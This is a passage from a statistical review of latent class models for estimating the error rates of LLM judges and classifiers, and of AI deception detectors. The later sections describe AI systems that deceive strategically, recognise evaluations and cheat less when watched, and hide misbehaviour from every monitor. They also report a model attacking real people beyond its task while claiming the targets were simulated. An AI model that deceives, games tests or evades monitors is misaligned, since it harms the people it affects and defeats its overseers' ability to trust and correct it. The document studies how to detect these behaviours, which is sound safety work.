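| Random forest: false positive rate | 1.0% (0.0–2.0) | 9.4% |
| Random forest: miss rate | 20.7% (16.5–24.7) | 47.7% |
| Prevalence, women | 8.4% (6.6–10.3) | 11.0% |
| Prevalence, men | 31% (29.3–33.8) | 30.5% |

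For the tumours, the intervals for all four error rates contain the true values, but both prevalence intervals miss them. For the census data, all four error-rate intervals miss, and so does the interval for the prevalence among women. Slote and Lee say the intervals contained the true parameters for both data sets, but their tables contradict this. They expect more iterations or more specific priors to improve the estimates. More iterations would not correct a wrong model, and their counts suggest the model was wrong in two ways.

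One problem is that accuracy differed between the populations. If the random forest had been equally accurate in both groups of tumours, its true error rates would have produced about 97 positives in group 1 and 22 in group 2, but the actual numbers were 109 and 10. The clustering probably caused this. It grouped tumours by the same measurements that the classifiers use, so the malignant tumours in group 2 look benign. The census data have the same problem. With equal accuracy for women and men, logistic regression would have been positive for about 214 women and 774 men, but it was positive for 123 and 866.

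The classifiers also shared errors on the census data. The fitted estimates imply that both classifiers were positive for about 15% of the men. If their errors were independent, the true error rates would give about 7.5%. Even if the classifiers' accuracy differed between the sexes, independent errors would give at most about 10%. Training on separate columns does not prevent shared errors, because a well-paid person with an ordinary education and job may look poorly paid in every column.

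Slote and Lee suggest checking independence with a goodness-of-fit test. But with two tests in two populations, the model has as many parameters as the data has free proportions, which leaves no degrees of freedom for checking the fit.

They also built a version that updates its estimates as each new case arrives. On the tumour data, it estimated the average of sensitivity and specificity at 96% for the random forest and 73% for a support vector machine. The same averages, calculated from the error rates they report using the labels, are 84% and 88%, so the method ranked the two classifiers in the wrong order.

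The assumption of constant accuracy may be just as doubtful for AI judges. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on which records of agents' actions it reads. Error rates estimated on one agent's records may therefore be wrong for another's.

### Ten verdicts from one judge

Developers often ask an AI judge the same question several times and combine the answers. Each answer can be treated as a separate test, so repeating the question seems to provide as many tests as needed. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang and Martinez checked whether this works.

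Zhang and Martinez used VerifyBench, a benchmark in which a judge sees a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. They took 150 items from the standard split, about half with correct responses, and 100 from a harder split, where 24% of the responses were correct. Human annotators had already labelled every response.

Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged each item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. The first prompt was the benchmark's own, the second also asked the judge to rate the item's difficulty, and the third left out the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself. Zhang and Martinez fitted the latent class model separately in each of the 42 settings (seven models, three prompts and two splits).

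The ten verdicts on an item were far from independent. Among items with the same true label, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, written ρ, ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on the standard split. To see what this costs, compare averages. The average of N equally correlated verdicts has a variance of (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N times that of a single verdict, while the average of n independent verdicts has a variance of 1/n times that of a single one. Setting these equal gives the effective number of verdicts:

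n = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For Qwen3-8B with the standard prompt, ρ was 0.71, so ten verdicts were worth 1.35 independent ones. Extra verdicts would hardly help, because this judge's verdicts can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or 1.41, independent ones, no matter how many there are. Across all the settings on the standard split, ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

The independence model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect responses that the judge accepts, missed the true value in all 42 settings. The model also underestimated the total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate, or 1 − J) in every setting, by a median of 31 percentage points.

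To see why, suppose a judge always repeats its first verdict on an item, which is an extreme case. Its ten verdicts on each item then agree, just as a perfect judge's would, so the model estimates the judge's error rate as zero, however often those verdicts are wrong. The real judges behaved much like this, since most items got nearly all acceptances or nearly all rejections.

### A model for correlated verdicts

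Zhang and Martinez's fix gives each item its own probability of acceptance. These probabilities follow one beta distribution among incorrect responses, with the false acceptance rate as its mean, and another among correct responses, with the judge's sensitivity as its mean. Given an item's probability, the verdicts on it are independent. This resembles a latent trait model in which every verdict depends on the trait in the same way. The beta-binomial model adds only one unknown, ρ, which is the same for correct and incorrect responses.

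The extra unknown raises the number of verdicts needed. All verdicts on an item come from the same judge, so only the number of acceptances matters, and N verdicts supply N free proportions. If the analyst knows ρ, three verdicts are enough to determine the prevalence and both error rates. Otherwise there are four unknowns, and four verdicts might seem to be enough. But Zhang and Martinez found two solutions that predict exactly the same results with four verdicts:

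| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 50% | 25.1% |
| False acceptance rate | 15% | 38.3% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 5.3% |
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Both have a positive J, so ruling out the mirror solution does not help. Zhang and Martinez proved that five verdicts identify the parameters for almost all possible values. If ρ is exactly 1, no number of verdicts is enough.

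On the benchmark, the new model's 95% intervals were much more reliable:

| Model and split | Covered prevalence | Covered false acceptance | Covered false rejection | Average width, false acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence, standard | 62% | 0% | 24% | 4 points |
| Independence, hard | 52% | 0% | 0% | 6 points |
| Beta-binomial, standard | 90% | 90% | 100% | 53 points |
| Beta-binomial, hard | 90% | 57% | 67% | 38 points |

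The 90% coverage on the standard split is an improvement, but the intervals for false acceptance span about half of all possible values. Intervals this wide accurately reflect how little the verdicts reveal about the judge, but they would rarely help anyone choose between two judges.

Most of the misses on the hard split come from seven settings in which the judge had no reference answer and J was zero or negative, meaning the judge was at least as likely to accept an incorrect response as a correct one. The model assumes a positive J, so it cannot represent these judges, and a user cannot detect the problem from the verdicts alone.

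A positive J is not enough either. Zhang and Martinez grouped the settings by the size of J and measured the average errors of the beta-binomial estimates. The last column shows how often the model ranked a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would score 50%:

| J | Settings | Error in prevalence | Error in total error rate | Correct ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
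| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points | 62.0 points | 48% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points | 16.1 points | 70% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points | 10.5 points | 85% |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points | 10.1 points | 96% |

The method therefore works best for judges that are already good. But when a judge's true total error rate is below 20%, an estimate that is off by 10 percentage points is still far off.

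Zhang and Martinez also simulated judges with a total error rate of 25%, giving ten verdicts on each of 250 items:

| ρ | Independence: average estimate | Coverage | Beta-binomial: average estimate | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.8% | 96% | 24.8% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 22.9% | 59% | 25.4% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 16.3% | 1% | 23.4% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 8.2% | 0% | 15.0% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 3.3% | 0% | 6.3% | 36% |

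The beta-binomial model works well at moderate correlations, but it removes less than half of the bias when ρ is above 0.7, as it was for six of the seven real judges with the standard prompt on the standard split. Its coverage is also lower in the simulations than on the benchmark, perhaps partly because the simulations used maximum likelihood instead of Bayesian fitting.

True labels improved estimates of prevalence but did not help with another task. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true labels of 10% of the items, the average error in prevalence fell from 12.2 to 2.7 points in settings with a positive J, and from 27.3 to 4.0 points in the other settings. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled items so that their share of correct responses nearly matched the whole sample's. But in simulations where the labelled items were chosen at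 random, the latent class model and prediction-powered inference were both approximately unbiased. Prediction-powered inference had slightly larger errors but needs fewer assumptions.

The labels did not help the model classify individual items. In settings with a positive J, the rate of correct ranking fell from 81% to 75%. The version with labels no longer assumes that J is positive, and it sometimes got the direction wrong when there were few labels and the judge was weak. Knowing the truth about some items adds little information about another item if the judge's verdicts on it are nearly uninformative.

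The study covers one kind of task and fairly small models, so its correlations may not hold for other tasks or larger models. Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating J from a small labelled sample before relying on any model fitted without labels.

### Nine judges from seven families

Different models might make more independent errors than one model asked ten times. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from the MNLI data set, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the majority label as the truth.

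The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With this value, the formula for effective verdicts gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right on about 99.98% of the items they agreed on. A model that assumes independence would therefore assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong verdict on the 29 items that all nine judges got wrong.

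Some of the correlation could arise because some items are harder for all the judges. Kohli simulated judges that erred independently within each of three levels of difficulty, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall from full independence when it was divided into three levels, and between 13% and 34%, depending on the data set, when it was divided into ten. The correlation is a problem for a latent class model whatever its cause, because varying difficulty also makes the judges conditionally dependent, as mild cases of a disease do for medical tests.

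A more serious objection is that some "shared errors" may be reasonable readings that lost the human vote, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed, they were worth 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the main task lowered the figure from 2.18 to 1.94.

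Kohli also compared ways of combining the verdicts on four data sets. The table shows the percentage of items that each method labelled correctly:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

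Dawid–Skene did clearly worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI and gained less than a point on AlphaNLI. It does much better when its assumptions hold. In a simulation with independent annotators of varying quality, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that its accuracy was six to seven percentage points higher than that of majority vote.

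The best single judge did better than every other real method on three of the four data sets, but nobody could have identified it without labels. Kohli measured how well Dawid–Skene labels items but did not report its estimates of the judges' error rates, so these results test the method's accuracy estimates only indirectly.

### Shared errors across model families

Kohli found that choosing judges from different developers does little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Pairs from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

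Larger surveys also found strong correlations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared hundreds of models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better judges are not necessarily more independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on the test, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

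A judge could also use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of its written answers. A classifier that does this is called an activation probe. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compares probes with written verdicts for 15 open-weight models on five data sets. It measures how often two models both accept the same false claim. This rate equals the product of the two models' separate rates of accepting false claims, plus the covariance of their errors.

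Pairs of probes of one common type jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written verdicts, after the researchers adjusted the verdicts to be "true" as often as the probes' were. The probes shared fewer errors only because each probe was more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the verdicts. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

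Gorbett and colleagues also tried an estimate of shared error based on Dawid and Skene's model. They meant it to be an upper bound, but on IMDB, a data set of film reviews, it fell below the true rate for most pairs of models.

Their alternative extends the logical bounds that come from disagreement by giving both models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. On three of the data sets, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, and this check could prove that at least 2–11% were. The check cannot detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

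### Modelling the dependence between judges

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) examines what can be estimated if the judges' errors may depend on each other in any way. Dawid and Skene's method then cannot identify a single answer, and an analyst can only obtain bounds, using outside evidence about the judges' accuracy.

Ignoring dependence between judges can reverse a conclusion even when the error rates are known. Suppose half of all items are positive. Two judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, but one is an exact copy of the other. A third, independent judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. If the copies vote positive and the third judge votes negative, the item has a 37% chance of being positive. A model that assumes independence counts the copied vote twice and gives a 58% chance.

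Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, avoid this by adding an interaction term for every pair of judges. The Ising model comes from physics, but here it is the same as the log-linear model described earlier with all of these pairwise terms included. In one version, the interactions are the same for positive and negative items, and the best way to combine the verdicts is still a weighted vote. In the other, the interactions differ between the classes, so the pattern of agreement among the judges is also evidence about the label.

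They proved that this evidence can matter however many judges there are. In their example, every judge is better than chance, but nearly all of them vote negative on some positive items. A model that assumes the judges vote independently given the true label always gets those items wrong. The votes are less lopsided on truly negative items, so a model that accounts for the pattern can distinguish them from the misjudged positives. The dependence among real judges may not be this helpful.

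The test on real data used six judges and three tasks. The researchers fitted all the models without labels and then measured the percentage of items labelled correctly:

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ising, interactions differ by class | 90 | 79 | 68 |
| Ising, same interactions | 88 | 77 | 64 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82 | 72 | 61 |
| Majority vote | 80 | 69 | 60 |

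With six judges, the larger Ising model has 43 unknowns and the verdicts provide 63 free proportions, so the number of unknowns does not rule out estimating them. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes the correct parameters and does not show that the fitting procedure finds them.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, explain the dependence between judges by assuming that they respond both to an answer's true quality and to hidden confounders, such as its length or style. For yes-or-no questions, their method first finds three groups of judges that are independent given these hidden variables. It then treats the groups like three tests in one population, but with four classes instead of two, one for each combination of quality and confounder. Another version, CARE-SVD, uses the correlations between numerical scores.

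They tested it with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On six data sets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest error every time, up to 26.8% below majority vote. On six others, the percentages of correct labels were:

| | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor (three groups) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
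| PKU-Better | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat both majority vote and Dawid–Skene on all six data sets. Dawid–Skene ranged from 10 points better than majority vote to 15 points worse, and CARE-SVD also fell below majority vote on three data sets. Kohli had expected methods of this kind to face the same limit as voting, but did not test them. The gains from CARE-Tensor and the Ising models suggest that modelling dependence can recover some of what an independence model loses. Both studies scored the labels, not the estimated error rates, so they don't show whether these models can reliably estimate how often a judge is wrong.

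CARE also has to identify which hidden variable is quality. By default, it chooses the one that produces the strongest shared variation in the judges' scores. If length influenced all the judges more than quality did, the method would mistake length for quality and treat quality as the confounder. Where this error seems possible, Zhao and colleagues suggest having people rate a small set of answers.

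## Could the method calibrate detectors of AI misalignment?

Developers use several kinds of detector to catch AI systems that deceive them, but nobody knows exactly how often each kind errs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with efficacy and limits that are "poorly understood". Latent class models were made for cases like this, with several imperfect tests and no gold standard, but their assumptions are harder to defend for deception than for infections.

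### Why trustworthy labels are scarce

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. It focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve an outcome. A false statement is not enough to establish this, since the system may be mistaken. The label depends on what the system believed and wanted, which researchers can only infer.

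An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Researchers can train an AI model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but such a model is probably more like the opossum. To find out, they would have to change the circumstances, such as what the user already knows, and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

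Another is role-play. MASK, a benchmark of AI honesty, includes a prompt that casts the AI as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were. MASK's procedure would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But the answer began "I snap to attention" and described the agent's posture and calm expression, so Gemini seemed to be writing fiction.

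Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they were likely to see such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models generally judged most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts taken from real applications. When asked who had written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted this guess, so it doesn't show that Gemini suspected a researcher while answering the President.

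The third is a changed belief. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even after being told to stop role-playing, an instruction that almost always ended the MASK role-plays. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false answer was honest.

Two ways of labelling the same transcript can also disagree. Smith and colleagues found low agreement between MASK, which checks whether the AI contradicted one chosen fact, and an LLM judge, which can read the whole transcript and look for any lie. In one transcript, an assistant for a church admitted that the staff knew about rodents in the building but invented reassuring details, such as a professional pest control service. MASK counted the answer as honest, and the judge counted it as deceptive. When Smith and colleagues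 read the transcripts themselves, they often sided with the judge. But if the judge's verdicts became the reference, the judge would automatically score 100%.

They consider five ways around the problem:

- Researchers could look for any statement that the AI believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Examples would be easier to produce, but researchers would still need to know what the AI believes, and role-play would remain ambiguous.
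- They could take labels from the AI's written reasoning. A stated plan to mislead is usually clear evidence. But this labels all unstated deception as honest, so a detector that recognised only written plans could get a perfect score.
- They could train model organisms. Ordinary training shapes actions more than beliefs and may produce only reflexes. Training on documents about a fictional world sometimes implants a belief and sometimes fails.
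- They could study misbehaviour in realistic tasks, where an AI's actions may contradict its words. But such behaviour usually has more possible explanations.
- They could hope that detectors trained on simple deception also work on strategic deception. That may turn out to be true, but confirming it would take examples of strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues consider these valuable but insufficient, though they don't think the difficulties are insurmountable. The second has probably become less reliable since they wrote. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

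### Cases, tests and populations

A brief literature search found no study that applied a latent class model to detectors of deception or misalignment. The closest precedents are for ordinary classifiers, such as those Slote and Lee trained on tumour data and census records. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) adapts the methods for diagnostic tests to classifiers in general. Its first model has two classifiers and one unlabelled data set, so the estimates would depend heavily on the priors.

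An investigator must first choose what counts as a case. If each case is an entire AI model, the condition might be "has a hidden goal", and prevalence is the share of models that have one. Many detectors can be run on the same models. For example, an auditing game that AISI published in December 2025 evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). Under independence, ten tests supply 1,023 free proportions for only 21 unknowns. But the medical studies needed hundreds or thousands of cases, and there are not that many separately trained frontier models. Researchers can create more cases by training model organisms, but then they already know which ones have the flaw.

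Transcripts are much easier to collect, and the condition is then "contains strategic deception". But a thousand transcripts from one AI model are less independent than a thousand patients, because many of them may show the same habit. Treating them as independent would give intervals that are too narrow.

Four kinds of detector could serve as tests:

| Detector | Evidence it uses | What else might set it off |
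| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation probe | The AI's internal activations | Fiction, or false statements without intent to mislead |
| Reader of written reasoning | Plans stated before the answer | Planning how a fictional character would lie |
| Follow-up questioning | Answers to questions such as "did you just lie?" | An AI that agrees with whatever the question suggests |
| Behavioural test | Contradictions between situations, or between words and actions | Ordinary mistakes and changed beliefs |

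Each detector must give one yes-or-no result per transcript. A probe produces a score for every word, so the investigator has to choose how to combine the scores and where to put the cut-off.

The choice of populations is restricted too. Researchers normally train a probe on one AI model's activations, and it can't simply be applied to another's, so the populations should usually be sets of transcripts from the same model. One set could come from tasks that give the model strong reasons to deceive, and another from tasks that give it weak reasons. Researchers could also use transcripts from tests as one population and transcripts from real use as another, or use mixtures that include transcripts from a model organism built from the same model.

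### Deception or something nearby

The latent class may not be strategic deception, because all four detectors in the table could also respond to role-play. Suppose 10,000 transcripts include 100 with strategic deception and 900 with deceptive role-play. Each detector flags 90% of both kinds and 2% of the remaining 9,000, with independent errors. The latent class model would fit perfectly and estimate a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 98% and a prevalence of 10%.

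These figures are correct for "says false things in or out of character". For strategic deception, prevalence is 1% and each detector's specificity is only 90%. Of the 1,080 transcripts each detector flags, 90 contain strategic deception. An investigator could remove obvious fiction first, but the White House example suggests people would disagree about what to remove.

Detectors can also give conflicting results about what an AI knew. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack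 would harm real people.

Someone reading the AI's written reasoning might attribute this to an honest mistake, while follow-up questioning would suggest that the AI knew better. A latent class model has to count one of these results as an error, and the choice depends largely on which result the other detectors agree with. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat the harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the AI calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning. An investigator could follow the same advice and choose a condition such as "attempted an unauthorised attack", which is easier to define than deception, but would then need detectors that track that condition.

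### From test cases to real use

The Hui–Walter model assumes that each detector is equally accurate in every population. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated the test cases.

Unequal accuracy could do a lot of damage if one population came from model organisms and the other from real use. Suppose that half the transcripts in the first population are deceptive, compared with 100 in 100,000 in the second. Two detectors each catch 90% of the organisms' deception but only 30% of the deception in real use. Their false positive rates are 1% everywhere, and their errors are independent. The fitted model gives these results:

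| | True value | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, organisms | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, real use | 30% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1.02% |
| Deceptive transcripts per 100,000, real use | 100 | 11 |

As in the medical examples, the population with the higher prevalence determines the estimated sensitivity. The low agreement between the detectors in real use then looks like a low rate of deception, and checking the model's fit would not reveal the mistake.

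Current AI models often notice when they are being tested, which is a reason to expect a difference between tests and real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's findings from before models were released. According to a Chinese news report on those findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them almost as often as US models.

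A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little or nothing about the size or direction of the effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

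In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled safety-critical situations in evaluations and in comparable real use at OpenAI. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

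For a latent class model, it matters whether recognising a test changes how often an AI misbehaves or how its misbehaviour looks to the detectors. A change in how often it misbehaves is a difference in prevalence, which the Hui–Walter model allows and even requires. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that added one line to a task, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.

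Running the same task with and without that line could provide two populations for calibrating detectors of cheating. The prevalence of cheating would differ enough between them for Fable 5.2, but not for Fable 5.1. It would still be doubtful that the detectors are equally accurate in both populations, because the 7% of runs that still involve cheating may not be typical cases of it. If the cheating in those runs is the least obvious, the detectors will be less sensitive to it.

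### When deception is rare

Suppose a developer runs two detectors on 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which are deceptive. Each detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, so each flags 80 deceptive transcripts and 999 honest ones. If their errors are independent, both flag 64 deceptive transcripts and about 10 honest ones, so 86% of the transcripts flagged by both are deceptive.

Now give the detectors' results a correlation of 0.1 among honest transcripts. This is modest compared with the average of 0.39 between the errors of Kohli's nine AI judges. It adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.1%, to the share of honest transcripts that both detectors flag. But 0.1% of the honest transcripts is about 99, which is nearly as many as all the deceptive ones:

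| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by both, deceptive | 64 | 64 |
| Flagged by both, honest | 10 | 109 |
| Flagged by both, total | 74 | 173 |
| Share of these that are deceptive | 86% | 37% |

To fit a latent class model, the developer could add a second population in which deception is more common. If accuracy and the correlation are the same in both, the independence model estimates that the first population contains 258 deceptive transcripts instead of 100. Its accuracy estimates are much better, with sensitivity correct at 80% and the false positive rate at 0.87% instead of 1%. That error of 0.13 percentage points still amounts to about 125 transcripts per detector.

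A third detector could replace the second population. Suppose it is as accurate as the other two and its errors are unrelated to theirs. The model again estimates that 258 transcripts are deceptive, but the third detector flags few of those the model wrongly counts as deceptive, so the model estimates the detector's sensitivity at 32% instead of 80%. The model also underestimated the independent test's accuracy in the medical examples, but here a weak correlation has a much larger effect because deception is rare.

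### Deception that looks honest to every detector

Apollo Research (2026) warns that an AI system that can deceive and can recognise evaluations might look benign during them and behave differently once deployed. If each case is an AI model, such a system has the condition but passes every behavioural test. A similar problem could arise if each case is a transcript and some deception leaves no trace that the available detectors respond to.

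Take 10,000 transcripts, 1,000 of them deceptive. In 600 of these, each of three detectors has a 90% chance of noticing the deception. The other 400 look honest to all three, which flag them only as often as they flag honest transcripts, 5% of the time. Errors are independent within each group. The expected numbers, rounded, are:

| Detectors that flag the transcript | Detectable deception | Concealed deception | Honest |
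| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 437 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 146 | 3 | 64 |
| 1 | 16 | 54 | 1,218 |
| 0 | 1 | 343 | 7,716 |

The last two columns have the same proportions, so a latent class model has no way to separate them. It puts the 600 detectable cases in one class and everything else in the other, and it fits perfectly:

| | True value | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 10% | 6% |
| Sensitivity of each detector | 56% | 90% |
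| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Deceptive transcripts that no detector flags | 344 | about 1 |

The true sensitivity is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5%, or 56%. Adding more detectors of the same kind would not help, because they would also flag 5% of the concealed cases. The model would still fit perfectly, and its intervals would narrow around the wrong values. This problem is worse than the one caused by extra hidden states in medicine, such as past infections, because patients in those states at least produced unusual test results.

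The counts would be the same whether none or all of the 9,400 transcripts in the second class were deceptive. So the 6% is best read as a minimum and the 90% as a maximum, even when the errors are independent within each group. AISI researchers similarly describe the amount of cheating detected by a monitor as a lower bound. They estimated the monitor's miss rate from examples of cheating that they had identified by hand, which have the same weakness as the latent class because people can only pick out cheating that they recognise.

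### Where the method could still help

Using detectors built on different principles is the most promising way to detect concealed cases. Jordan Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that AI systems that deliberately misbehave can usually still be caught, for instance through their written reasoning or because they admit it. He also thinks that hidden goals researchers have deliberately trained into a model can usually be found, for instance by examining its internals. If he is right, several quite different kinds of evidence are informative, at least for now.

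However, adding one new kind of detector is not enough. Suppose a fourth detector, perhaps a probe, catches 70% of the deceptive transcripts in the last example, whether concealed or not, and has a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 280 of the 400 concealed cases. The two-class model still fits perfectly, because it counts those 280 as false positives and estimates the probe's specificity at 92% instead of the true 95%.

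A fifth detector that works like the fourth but errs independently of it would expose the problem. Both would flag about 218 of the 9,400 transcripts that the model had classed as honest. If their errors in that class were independent, the expected number would be 57. The surplus could also come from shared false positives, so someone would have to read those transcripts. In this example, about 196 of the 218 are deceptive, so reading them would uncover far more deception than reading the same number chosen at random.

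Investigators can use model organisms to build sets of transcripts in which the proportion of deceptive ones is known. Suppose an organism deceives in every transcript, and investigators mix its transcripts with ordinary ones that contain almost no deception. A detector flags 12% of a mixture that is one-tenth deceptive and 44% of a mixture that is half deceptive. The share flagged rises by 32 percentage points as prevalence rises by 40, so J, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, is 32/40, or 0.8. The false positive rate is 12% − 0.1 × 80%, or 4%, and the sensitivity is 4% + 80%, or 84%. This calculation requires only one detector and does not assume that errors are independent.

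Investigators who know which transcripts came from the organism could count each detector's errors. The mixtures are more useful for testing the latent class model, by hiding the labels, fitting the model to the results of several detectors, and checking whether it recovers the known error rates. With the labels, investigators can also measure how strongly the detectors' errors are correlated and use the result as a prior for real transcripts. Adding more mixtures would not test whether the errors are independent, just as adding populations did not in the earlier examples. These results all describe the organism's deception, which may be more reflexive than strategic.

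False positive rates are a more realistic target than sensitivities. In the example with 100,000 transcripts, each detector flags 1,079. If the developer assumes that at most 100 transcripts are deceptive, then between 979 and 1,079 of those flags are false. The false positive rate is therefore between 0.98% and 1.08%, however the detectors' errors are correlated. Concealed deception hardly affects this rate, and the model also estimated it correctly in the concealed-case example. Developers need the rate to estimate how many false alarms their staff will have to review.

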